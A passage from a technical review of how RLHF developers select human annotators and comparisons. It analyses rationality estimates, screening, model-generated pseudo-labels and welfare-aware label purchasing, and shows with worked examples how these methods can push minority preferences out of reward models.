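$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big).$$

An annotator with a rationality of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high rationality almost always picks the response with the higher reward. The reward $r$ has no subscript because all annotators share it and differ only in how closely they follow it.

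At each step, the algorithm either acts, earning a reward it cannot observe, or pays an annotator to compare two items. In one example, it recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper the student finds more relevant. It keeps a probability for each possible set of relevance scores, simulates what could follow from each option, and chooses the one with the highest expected total reward. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had already proposed asking the annotator whose next answer would be most informative. The newer algorithm also looks several steps ahead and takes annotators' prices into account.

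Across 20 versions of this task, choosing a particular professor worked much better than choosing one at random. The algorithm also learned the relevance scores more accurately than methods that first collect a fixed batch of answers. This second comparison favors the algorithm, because the fixed methods relied on a professor with a rationality of 0.01. With the relevance scores in the paper's example, this professor would pick the most relevant kind of paper over the least relevant one only 51.7% of the time.

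Freedman and colleagues estimate rationality by having every annotator compare the same two items. If an annotator picks the worse item a share $P$ of the time, their rationality is $\log\frac{1-P}{P}$, on a scale common to all annotators. But the developer has to know which item is worse. On the contested pair from the running example, a developer who treats either group's favourite as the better response would give the other group a rationality of −2.2.

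This problem doesn't arise in the paper's other application, where three kinds of COVID-19 test take the place of annotators. A patient is either infected or not, so when tests disagree, at least one is wrong. Freedman and colleagues say they assume shared values and leave conflicting values to social choice theory. They also warn that rationality estimates could correlate with education or cultural background, so that a biased estimate leads the algorithm to neglect some groups.

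### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator in one step. They also let rationality vary by topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and music recommendations badly. Their rule extends the D-optimal design used for selecting prompts. One label on a comparison with feature difference $z$ adds this much Fisher information:

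$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}, \qquad p = \sigma(\beta\,\theta^{\top} z).$$

The three factors are the square of the annotator's rationality, the slope of the choice curve at the predicted probability $p$, and the outer product of the feature difference with itself. At each step, the algorithm picks the comparison and annotator that together most increase the determinant of the total information.

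The feature difference is the same whoever answers. For any given comparison, the choice between annotators therefore depends only on $\beta^2 p(1-p)$.

In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, this method estimated the reward parameters with an average error of 1.25. The error was 1.48 when the algorithm selected only the comparisons, 2.16 when it selected only the annotators, and 3.30 when both were selected at random. All the simulated annotators shared one reward, so the result shows only that the method is good at avoiding noisy annotators.

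### How dissent becomes noise

Neither paper works out what would happen if annotators had different rewards, but it can be derived from the formulas. Suppose the reward model, fitted to everyone's labels, scores one response 1 point higher than another. The table shows how often a group chooses the higher-scoring response, the rationality it would get, and how much information the formula would then assign to one of its labels.

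| Group chooses the leading response | Rationality | Information per label, relative to a rationality of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 6.9 | 0.24 |
| 92% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | −1.0 | 1.00 |

A label from the group at 55% carries about a twentieth as much information as one from the group at 73%, so the algorithm will rarely collect one. But members of that group may hold firm views that match the pooled ranking on some questions and oppose it on others. The model can't represent this pattern, so it treats the disagreement as random.

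Estimating annotators' rationality can remove most of a minority group's influence even before any selection. In the running example, suppose that A supplies 800 labels and B supplies 200, that the groups agree on 60% of comparisons and have opposite preferences on the rest, and that everyone gives their group's usual answer 90% of the time. If the model treats all annotators alike, the reward for A's favourite is 1.05 higher on the contested comparisons. If the model instead estimates B's rationality along with the rewards, with A's fixed at 1, the best fit gives B a rationality of about 0.22 and raises the lead to about 1.92, close to the 2.20 that A's labels alone would produce.

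The selection rule then makes the problem worse. Under the fitted model, a label from A carries about seven times as much information as one from B on the agreed comparisons and nearly ten times as much on the contested ones, so the rule would select only members of A as long as any were available. B can be excluded even when the rationality estimate is statistically unbiased and fits the data best, so checking estimates for errors would not be enough to prevent this.

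Rating annotators by topic can make the exclusion harder to see. Suppose B has a rationality of 1 on factual topics and 0.2 on questions of value, while A has 1 on both. The algorithm might split the factual labels evenly between the groups and get all the value labels from A. If 60% of the labels concern facts, B supplies 30% of the total. Since B makes up 20% of the pool, its selection ratio is 1.5. B would then look over-represented in a count by group, even though it supplies none of the labels on questions of value.

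Negative rationality is a worse problem. Because the formula squares $\beta$, a group with a rationality of −1 gets the same informativeness score as one with +1, so the algorithm queries it just as often. But the model reverses the group's answers, so each vote for the second response raises the reward of the first. Liu and colleagues define rationality as non-negative, which would set such a group's rationality to zero and stop the algorithm from querying it. They don't state this limit where they describe fitting the parameters to real data.

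### Why the most rational annotator may not be asked

One reply is that these algorithms don't simply pick the most rational annotators. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative, and conclude that legal questions shouldn't go only to lawyers. This is because an annotator who picks the better response every time doesn't show whether its lead is 5 or 50. Occasional mistakes reveal the size of the lead, because people make them more often when the responses are close.

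This is correct, but it helps dissenters very little. The quantity $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ is highest when the annotator picks the leading response about 92% of the time. A less rational annotator is more informative only above that point, and a group at 55% is far below it. For a group with a rationality of 0.2 to be more informative than one with a rationality of 1, the lead would have to exceed about 4.8, where the more rational group picks the leading response over 99% of the time. So the algorithm would consult the dissenting group mainly on comparisons where the model leaves almost no room for dissent.

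The proof assumes that everyone has the same values, so the theorem supports including people who make different numbers of mistakes, but not people with different values.

### The test on PRISM

PRISM records who gave each rating, so Liu and colleagues could test their method on real people's choices. They converted the ratings from the first turn of each conversation into 42,306 comparisons, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated a rationality for each group on each topic, then allowed each method 5,000 labels.

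The reward model trained with dual selection predicted choices in the held-out data better than the alternatives did, and it also did better on outside benchmarks. With labels selected in batches of 50, it picked the better response 90.6% of the time on the easy part of AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, compared with 79.0% for random selection. On Python coding problems, dual selection scored 58.0% and random selection 53.4%.

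The gains were smaller when measured by participants' own ratings. Each reward model chose among the two to four responses to a PRISM prompt, and the chosen responses' ratings averaged 69.7 out of 100 with dual selection and 68.7 with random selection. With batches of 100, the difference fell to half a point. Selecting only the annotators scored 0.6 points higher than random selection with the smaller batches and 0.2 points lower with the larger ones, so the benefit of choosing annotators is uncertain.

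Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many of the 5,000 labels came from each of the 14 groups, or how accurately the reward model predicted each group's choices. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether dual selection neglected any group. The average can be higher even when some groups are neglected, as happened with PRISM's all-White panels.

The rationality estimates may also be unreliable. Fourteen groups and 22 topics make 308 combinations, so even the whole training set has only about 110 comparisons per combination. With 110 labels and a reward gap of 1, a group whose true rationality is 0.2 would get a negative estimate about 15% of the time by chance. Liu and colleagues set every group's rationality to 1 on the first topic to fix the scale. Setting one group's value would have been enough, and setting all 14 assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that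 topic.

The method held up well in a simulation with wrong estimates, but the simulation only added positive errors to the true values. A group that the algorithm ignores would have an estimate that is too low.

PRISM participants also rated only answers to their own prompts, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm could give one group's comparison to another group to judge. The shared prompts in Community Alignment would allow a better test.

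### Methods that look for different opinions

Other researchers don't assume that annotators share one opinion. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) trained a classifier with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator on top of a shared language model. Each head can learn how its annotator regularly disagrees with the others, so the classifier doesn't treat that disagreement as noise.

The researchers used two datasets of hate speech labels. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people. The other has 27,665 social media posts, each with at least three labels from a pool of 18 people. They compared several ways of choosing the next label. One picks the annotator whose prediction head is most uncertain. Another, called group-level entropy, combines the heads and picks the text on which the combined prediction is most uncertain.

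Group-level entropy worked well on both datasets, while the individual version did well only on the larger one. Performance levelled off after about 30% of the labels. With that share, a related rule, which picks the texts on which the heads' predictions vary most, reached 94% of the full-data score. The model with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best ordinary model, but was much better at predicting which texts people would disagree about. In preliminary tests, asking every available annotator about fewer texts worked better than asking one annotator about each of many.

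Separate heads can lead to the opposite mistake, however. A rule based on individual uncertainty will keep selecting an annotator who answers at random, just as an entropy rule keeps selecting evenly split prompts. A rationality-based rule avoids this annotator but also passes over the dissenter. The method also needs annotators to stay long enough for the model to learn their habits, which is hard to achieve with a large crowd of occasional contributors.

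van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, first select a text and then choose one person to label it. They were inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. Besides random choice, they tested three ways of picking the annotator:

- **Label minority** picks the person who has most often given the label that is currently rarest in the data.
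- **Semantic diversity** picks the person for whom the new text differs most from those they have already labelled.
- **Representation diversity** picks the person whose past texts and labels are least like those of the other available annotators.

Their most informative dataset, DICES, has 990 conversations with a language model. A pool of 172 people judged whether the model's replies were safe, and each conversation received about 73 judgements. The table gives F1 scores, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Divergence measures how far predictions are from an annotator's labels, so lower is better. The worst-served annotators are the tenth with the worst scores on each measure.

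| Method on DICES | Labels saved | F1, average annotator | F1, worst-served | Divergence, worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0% | 37.1 | 12.3 | 0.479 |
| Random text, random annotator | 37% | 43.2 | 16.7 | 0.453 |
| Uncertain text, semantic diversity | 38% | 43.9 | 18.4 | 0.447 |
| Random text, representation diversity | 30% | 43.1 | 16.9 | 0.370 |

Measured by F1, choosing annotators at random achieves about 70% of the best method's improvement for the worst-served annotators. Representation diversity has a clear advantage only on the other measure, and it predicted the overall distribution of labels less accurately than random choice did (a divergence of 0.142, compared with 0.100). In a dataset about dehumanizing comments, with about three labels per text, the worst-served annotators had an F1 score of 0 under all the reported methods. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude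 that their approach needs a large and varied pool of annotators.

Most preference datasets have far fewer than 73 opinions per item, so the results on DICES show what is possible with unusually rich data. The label minority rule has no direct equivalent for comparisons, where neither "first" nor "second" is a minority opinion. Representation diversity would transfer more easily, because an algorithm can compare annotators by the kinds of response they have preferred. Choosing annotators at random would need no changes, and on this evidence it is a strong baseline.

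### Screening applicants and labels

A hiring test can have the same effect as a rationality estimate. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. A simple calculation shows how much such a test could matter. Suppose applicants answer 20 questions and must match the researchers on at least 15 to be hired. The researchers share group A's views, and everyone gives their own group's usual answer 90% of the time.

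| Contested questions in the test | Members of A who pass | Members of B who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 of 20 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 of 20 | 99% | 1% |

With eight contested questions on the test, B makes up 20% of applicants but only about 0.3% of the workforce. Unless the developer wants annotators to apply its own standard, it should leave contested questions out. The remaining questions still screen out careless applicants here, since someone who chose at random would pass only about 2% of the time.

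Developers can also screen labels after collecting them. Some drop comparisons on which annotators disagree, as HelpSteer3 did when the disagreement was strong. In a strict version, three people from the mixed pool label each comparison and the developer keeps only unanimous results. On contested comparisons, 74% of individual choices favour A's preferred response, so all three people agree 42% of the time. They agree 73% of the time on comparisons where the two groups agree. Screening therefore reduces the contested share of the data from 40% to 28%. A's preferred response wins 96% of the contested comparisons that remain, so the reward model would predict near-consensus on questions where about a quarter of individual choices went the other way.

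Filtering by agreement with an existing model goes further. If that model ranks A's preferred response above B's on a contested comparison, the filter discards every label that favours B's, whoever gave it. The remaining labels all favour A's response, so its fitted lead has no upper limit. The training data for MR3 went through a filter of this kind.

A more basic criticism is that annotators who choose different responses may still agree on which ones are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people assessed three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one that most people accepted. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia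 became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

Chua and colleagues attribute this to cultural, regional and historical perspectives that coexist within one country, but their main figure doesn't establish that explanation. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that a winner-takes-all rule can discard popular answers, which is a criticism of how developers combine labels rather than how they screen people.

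An annotator who finds both responses acceptable but has to choose one may choose at random, and the model will then give them a low rationality score. The score is low because the question had no option for "both", not because the annotator was careless or disagreed with the others. Letting annotators mark responses as equally good would separate indifference from carelessness and dissent.

### Keeping only the disagreements

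In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each country, starting from a "global" model trained on broad preference data. The basic version reverses the usual filter by keeping only the comparisons on which a country's annotators disagree with the global model. The idea is that the model learns little from comparisons it already predicts correctly.

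They also give less weight to larger departures, which they treat as more likely to be mistakes. If the global model gives the annotator's choice a probability $p$ below one half, the standard weight is $p/(1-p)$. A choice with a predicted probability of 40% gets a weight of 0.67, while one at 10% gets 0.11. In the running example, a pooled model gives B's usual choice on contested comparisons a 26% chance, so the weight is 0.35.

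The researchers tested this on PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The table shows average accuracy for two starting models, both overall and on only the comparisons where annotators disagreed with the first model. For the last row, the researchers relaxed the filter to also keep some comparisons where the global model's predictions mildly agreed with the annotators' choices.

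| Training data | OpenAssistant, all comparisons | Tülu 3, all comparisons | OpenAssistant, departures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27.4% |
| Departures only | 46.9% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Departures, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Relaxed filter, weighted | 63.4% | 61.8% | 28.7% |

Training only on departures made the models worse than guessing overall. Departures are all cases where the global model was wrong, so the new model learns to reverse it even on questions where everyone agrees. Adding weights fixed this and gave a small improvement over ordinary training with OpenAssistant, but not with Tülu 3. In a separate OpenAssistant test, the filter scored 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same number of comparisons chosen at random, so the selection did matter.

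The best OpenAssistant version predicted departures hardly better than ordinary training did, so learning distinctive preferences can explain little of its higher average. Some countries in the test also had little more than 20 participants, so testing on 15% of them meant testing on only about three people.

The weighting brings back the assumption that the filter was meant to avoid. Oh and colleagues argue that mild departures show subtle cultural differences, while strong ones are more likely to be errors or extreme opinions. That is sensible for a factual question, but the size of a disagreement can't show whether it is a mistake. If a country's annotators consistently reject a response that the global model strongly favours, the method gives the least weight to their clearest difference from everyone else.

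### Telling carelessness from dissent

A better test is whether annotators give the same answer when they see a comparison again. If someone chooses a particular response with probability $q$ each time, two answers given some time apart will match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The table applies this to the running example, where 40% of comparisons are contested and the pooled ranking follows A.

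| Annotator | Agrees with the pooled ranking | Repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 90% | 82% |
| Member of B | 58% | 82% |
| Someone choosing at random | 50% | 50% |
| Someone always choosing the response on the left | 50% | 0%, if the responses swap sides |

A typical member of B agrees with the pool about as often as someone who isn't reading the responses, even though repeated questions show that B is as reliable as A. About 17 repeated comparisons are usually enough to tell an 82% match rate from a 50% one. That is practical for regular annotators but too many for people who give only 20 labels each, so a developer may have to combine the repeats from members of the same group.

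The threshold shouldn't be too strict, because the PRISM-X participants often contradicted themselves and there is little reason to think most of them were careless. Repeats should come late enough that people don't remember their first answer, and the two responses should swap sides.

An annotator can answer consistently and still be wrong, for example by giving the same incorrect dosage every time. For questions with a checkable answer, the developer should test accuracy directly. For questions of value, it can check whether members of a group agree with one another when they disagree with the pooled ranking. Two members of B would match on 82% of contested comparisons, while two people choosing at random would match on half. The developer can also fit a separate reward to the group. If the group's choices become much easier to predict, the shared reward was the problem, because careless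 choices would remain unpredictable.

The developer can then estimate rationality from the repeats and not from agreement with the pool. If a share $m$ of the answers match, then

$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2m-1}}{2}.$$

A match rate of 82% gives $q = 0.9$ for both groups, so they should receive the same rationality. With equal rationality, the lead of A's favourite on the contested comparisons falls from 1.92 to 1.05, the same as in the ordinary pooled fit. This stops the algorithm from choosing A for its supposed reliability, but it doesn't guarantee B any particular number of labels. If the target requires a particular number, the developer still has to set a quota for each topic, so that B's labels don't all go to questions of fact.

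## Sharing out human labels when a model supplies the rest

Many developers save money by buying human labels for only some comparisons and filling in the rest with pseudo-labels, which are preferences predicted by a model. Pseudo-labels misrepresent people whose preferences the model predicts badly, unless developers ask those people directly.

Suppose each of the 1,000 comparisons in the running example is assigned to one person, with 800 going to members of A and 200 to members of B, and 40% of each group's comparisons are contested. The developer can pay for 200 human labels and spreads them at random. A model labels the other 800, and on every contested comparison it gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred, as if everyone belonged to A. Members of B then answer only 16 of their 80 contested comparisons. The first response's fitted lead is 1.88, compared with 1.05 if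 people had supplied every label. B still has a fifth of the human labels and a fifth of the whole dataset, so its selection ratio is 1.00 by either measure. Asking B about all 80 contested comparisons would return the lead to 1.05 and use fewer than half of the human labels, but the developer would have to know which 80 to ask about.

### What routers optimize

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a router that decides whether a person or a language model labels each comparison. The researchers built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixes of these labels and scored each model on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the response marked as better. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the score from features of the human-labelled comparisons, such as how many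 had long prompts or how many had similar responses. For a new dataset, the router simulates many ways of dividing the comparisons and keeps the one with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mix of about 37% human labels and the rest from a model beat human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels and that the most complex may be just as hard for people as for the model.

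Replacing people's answers with GPT-4's on the other 63% therefore raised the score. Some of the replaced answers were presumably mistakes, but others may have been sincere disagreement with the benchmark's answer key, and RewardBench counts both as errors. The objective does not depend on who gave a label, so the router would send a community's contested questions to GPT-4 whenever that improved the score. The score is also an imperfect guide to quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that rises on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on newer tests.

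Their own pipeline, which starts from 40 million comparisons, uses human labels mainly to test the reward model and to guide the language models that relabel other comparisons. In each of eight rounds, it finds human-labelled comparisons that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and for each one retrieves up to eight similar comparisons from a pool with unverified labels. Language models then relabel these, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. A second stage processes the remaining tens of millions without human involvement. A group's disagreements with the reward model can steer this search only if the human-labelled set includes that group's choices. The annotators also follow written guidelines for each comparison, so their labels partly reflect the developer's standard.

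*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends people only the comparisons that a language model has probably mislabelled. The language model labels everything, a reward model trains on those labels, and the method ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. If the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the method reverses it without asking anyone. People label the comparisons next to these in the ranking, and the process repeats. On a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, the resulting labels were about as accurate as full human labelling, with 6–7% of the human effort.

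The method assumes that one true reward function exists, which is reasonable for a company adapting a model to its own needs but risky for a divided population. If the language model's labels consistently match A's preferences, the reward model learns those preferences, and the contested comparisons end up among those that supposedly need no human label. Xu and colleagues do check a small sample of these with users. However, in the running example, a mixed panel would agree with about 84% of such labels, which looks acceptable, while members of B would agree with only 58%.

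Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, divide a budget between true labels and people's preferences among AI outputs. They aim to estimate properties of the whole data distribution as precisely as possible, and that precision again doesn't measure how well the data represent any one person.

### Giving each person a utility

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make that the objective. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with $N$ people and $M$ comparisons for each. A base model uses person $i$'s written profile to predict the chance $\hat p_{ij}$ that they prefer the first response in comparison $j$. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when they do and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the set of comparisons with purchased labels, the person's utility is

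$$U_i(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the developer buys the label}\\ 1-\mathbb E\big[(Y_{ij}-\hat p_{ij})^2\big] & \text{if the base model supplies it.}\end{cases}$$

Utility here means the accuracy of the labels recorded for a person, not how well the finished model serves them. A purchased label counts as perfectly accurate. In the running example, suppose a model ignores who is answering and predicts 90% for the usual choice on agreed comparisons and 74% for A's favourite on contested ones. Members of A have a utility of 0.90, and members of B have a utility of 0.75.

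The developer chooses the labels that maximize total welfare within the budget:

$$J(S)=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w_i\,\big(\varepsilon+U_i(S)\big)^{\rho}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is $\gamma$ times as large for members of a priority group as for everyone else. For an educational assistant, the priority group might be students who want guidance instead of short answers. The inequality parameter $\rho$ controls how much extra weight goes to people with low utility. This extra weight is zero at $\rho = 1$ and grows as $\rho$ falls. (At $\rho = 0$, a logarithm replaces the power and the factor $1/\rho$.) The shift $\varepsilon$, a small positive constant, reduces the extra weight.

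WAPA buys labels one at a time, always taking the one with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i \times \big(\hat U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error that the label would remove, and $\hat U_i$ is the person's estimated utility, which WAPA updates after each choice. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, someone with a utility of 0.77 gets about 26% more weight than someone at 0.82, because the last factor is $(1.32/1.27)^6 \approx 1.26$ times as large. A priority weight of 2 doubles a person's weight whatever their utility. In the running example, the gap between A and B is wide enough for the inequality parameter alone to double B's weight.

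These errors depend on choices that nobody has observed yet, so WAPA asks three larger models to predict them from the same profiles. If their average prediction is $\hat\mu$, the estimated error is

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2 = (\hat p-\hat\mu)^2+\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu).$$

The score is high where the base model's predictions differ from those of the larger models, or where the larger models' predictions are uncertain. If the larger models predict B's views accurately, a contested comparison scores 0.50 for a member of B and 0.12 for a member of A. But if they make the base model's mistake of predicting 74% for everyone, it scores 0.19 for both, and WAPA does not favor asking B. The method can therefore find neglected people only if some other model already predicts their views better than the base model does.

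### What the theorems guarantee

Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group below its required level even when the budget was enough to reach it. In their construction, two people have one comparison each and the developer can buy one label. Suppose the first person starts with a utility of 0.6 and the second with 0.3. Asking the second person raises the average more, even if the application requires perfect labels for the first. Maximizing the average favours the worse-served person here, so the theorem is about missing requirements set in advance, not about neglecting the worst-served. Whenever the budget can meet every group's requirement, some set of group weights produces an allocation that meets them all. The right weights depend on the data, and raising one group's weight may not be enough.

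If $\rho$ is negative enough, WAPA's objective selects the allocation with the highest possible minimum utility, whatever the priority weights. The theorem assumes that only one allocation achieves this. The required $\rho$ can be extreme. With 77 people, a priority weight of 2, and minimum utilities of 0.871 and 0.870 under the best two allocations, the proof's condition requires $\rho$ to be below about −6,000, so a value of −5 is a mild preference for equality by comparison.

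The greedy rule also achieves the highest estimated welfare possible for its budget. A label changes only the utility of the person who gives it, and each further label from that person adds no more than the one before, so taking the largest gain first never rules out a better combination. The guarantee covers only estimated welfare, so it would hold even if the larger models were wrong about everyone.

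### Results with a fifth of the labels

The main experiments use Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas. A language model also supplied the personas' preferences, so a "human" label here is a model-made label that the researchers keep hidden until the method selects it. The four main sets represent Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, with 67 to 77 personas each and just over 600 comparisons per persona. The researchers randomly chose a tenth of the personas as the priority group. The table gives utilities out of 100, averaged over the four sets.

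| Labels | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| Larger models only | 85.1 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Base model, 20% bought at random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Base model, 20% bought by entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| Base model, 20% bought by WAPA, γ = 1 and ρ = 1 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| Base model, 20% bought by WAPA, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 |

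Entropy selection, which collects human labels where the base model's prediction is closest to 50–50, raised average utility by about 1.1 to 1.2 points over random selection. But it changed the utility of the worst-served tenth of personas by only −0.04 to +0.61 points. A likely reason is that the base model is often confidently wrong about these personas, so its uncertainty doesn't show where their labels are needed.

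WAPA did much better on every measure, though much of its advantage comes from the larger models. Using their predictions as pseudo-labels, without buying any labels at all, did about as well on average as buying a fifth of the labels at random, and better for the worst-served tenth. When the researchers used the larger models' predictions for all the comparisons without purchased labels, WAPA's average lead over random selection fell from about 4.8 points to 1.6. (They kept the original selections, so WAPA was still targeting the base model's errors.)

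With $\rho$ at 1, doubling the priority weight sent over a third of the budget to the priority group, a tenth of the people (a selection ratio above 3.3). This happened because the rule collects every label above a cut-off, and doubling the weight moves many of the group's comparisons above that cut-off at once. The group's utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while average utility and that of the worst-served tenth fell. Setting $\rho$ to −5 limited the shift, since the group's extra weight shrank as its labels improved.

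Without a priority group, lowering the inequality parameter from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served tenth of personas by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. In another test, the researchers gave priority to the tenth with the lowest estimated utility at the start. That group gained more than 3 points, but the tenth that was worst served at the end, which could include different personas, lost 0.23 to 0.63 points.

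The parameters had more effect when Ding and colleagues applied WAPA to survey answers from real people, 3,130 Americans who had each answered the same 30 questions. WAPA was 4.1 to 4.6 points better than random selection on average, while entropy selection was no better than random. Changing from equal weights to $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=-5$ raised the worst-served tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered the average by less than half a point. The base model's accuracy varied much more between these respondents. In the Midwest, for instance, the worst-served tenth started at 0.24 and the average was 0.43, so the inequality parameter gave that tenth nearly four times the weight.

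### What remains after training

Better labels for someone matter only if they change the trained model, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by DPO on each Roleplay dataset, with the persona's profile in the prompt. They then tested how well it predicted new choices. The table shows the results for the African personas.

| Training labels | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
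|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 83.36 | 78.40 | 82.25 |
| 20% bought at random | 84.07 | 79.64 | 83.06 |
| WAPA, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 84.74 | 81.12 | 84.00 |
| WAPA, γ = 2, ρ = 1 | 84.72 | 81.25 | 83.90 |
| WAPA, γ = 1, ρ = −5 | 84.77 | 81.21 | 83.98 |
| WAPA, γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 84.77 | 81.23 | 83.98 |
| All labels bought | 85.01 | 81.82 | 84.06 |

WAPA still beat random selection. Across the four sets, it achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that buying every label would have brought, but that full improvement was only 1.4 to 1.9 points. With a larger Llama model, the full improvement was greater, and WAPA achieved about 30% of it.

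The welfare priorities had little effect. The researchers compared them only in the African and North American sets, where no outcome moved by more than 0.13 points across the four settings. With $\rho$ at 1, doubling the priority weight had improved the priority group's labels by 9 to 10 points, yet the trained model predicted that group's choices about 0.1 points worse in both sets. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that sending a third of the budget to these personas made the model better at predicting their choices.

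The model may mostly have learned the general skill of inferring a choice from a profile, which labels from any persona can teach. The average improvement was about as large for personas who had supplied no labels, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a developer of this kind of model should focus more on choosing comparisons that reveal the base model's mistakes than on dividing the labels fairly between people.

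There are two reasons not to extend that advice to reward models in general. First, a model generated the synthetic personas' choices from their profiles, whereas demographic facts explain little of how real people label text. Second, WAPA's trained model takes the profile as input, so it can give A and B different answers. An ordinary reward model gives both the same reward, so it still matters whom the developer asks about contested comparisons. The survey experiment might have tested the first point, but it stopped before training.

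A small human evaluation was also inconclusive. Thirteen raters ranked the trained models' responses by how well they suited a persona's profile, giving 128 rankings across 96 selected cases. WAPA's average rank was 2.30 out of 4, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. But in the 20 cases ranked by several people, the raters agreed on which of two responses was better only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. All the WAPA responses came from models trained with equal weights, so the evaluation didn't test the welfare priorities.

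### Inferring the answers of people nobody asked

Adaptive group elicitation relies even more explicitly on inference. In *Whom to Query for What*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask a few people one question per round and infer everyone else's answers. A language model picks the question that should reveal most about the group. A graph neural network links people through their demographics and previous answers, and places similar people close together. The method then divides people into clusters, questions the person at the centre of each, and predicts the others' answers. It adds these predictions to each person's history and uses them to choose the next question, so a wrong prediction can affect later questions.

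The researchers tested this on three opinion surveys, training on respondents from the American South and inferring the answers of respondents in the West. On an election survey, where they questioned a tenth of respondents per round, accuracy after four rounds was 12.6% higher in relative terms than with the best alternative. The next table shows accuracy on the same survey for all respondents and for the 5% whose answers were hardest to infer.

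| People asked in each round | Everyone | Hardest to infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| 30%, at random | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 30%, chosen by the method | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| 50%, at random | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| 50%, chosen by the method | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Asking people adds 49 points to what inference achieves for the 5% whose answers are hardest to infer, but less than five points overall, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure might reasonably decide not to ask. The questions offered only support or opposition, so the inferred answers for the hardest-to-infer group were wrong more often than a coin toss would have been. The group's gain is so large partly because Ding and colleagues defined the group by how much observing its members' answers improved predictions. Even so, the method helped these people considerably more than random selection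 did with the same number of interviews.

Even when a model infers someone's label accurately, one can object that the person has not been consulted. How serious this objection is depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators have. If they supply evidence, a correct prediction is as useful as a reply, and the only issue is how often predictions are wrong and for whom. If they hold authority, accuracy isn't enough, just as few people would accept an election in which officials filled in the ballots of predictable voters, even if they got every one right. Those voters would lose the chance to change their minds, reject the question or vote against their own interests. Inferring labels from similar people also takes away the chance to disagree with one's own group, and those disagreements are where a minority within a minority most needs to be heard.

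Like adaptive inference, a random survey lets a few people stand for many because asking everyone is unaffordable. But the survey gives everyone the same chance of being asked, and nobody records answers in the names of those left out. Under adaptive inference, someone whose answers the model predicts confidently may have almost no chance of being asked, and so of showing that the predictions are wrong. Reserving part of the budget for people chosen at random would restore some of that chance. The remaining pseudo-labels would still be predictions, not votes, so a developer that claims public authority for its model should count only the people it actually asked.

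## Measuring and correcting the shift

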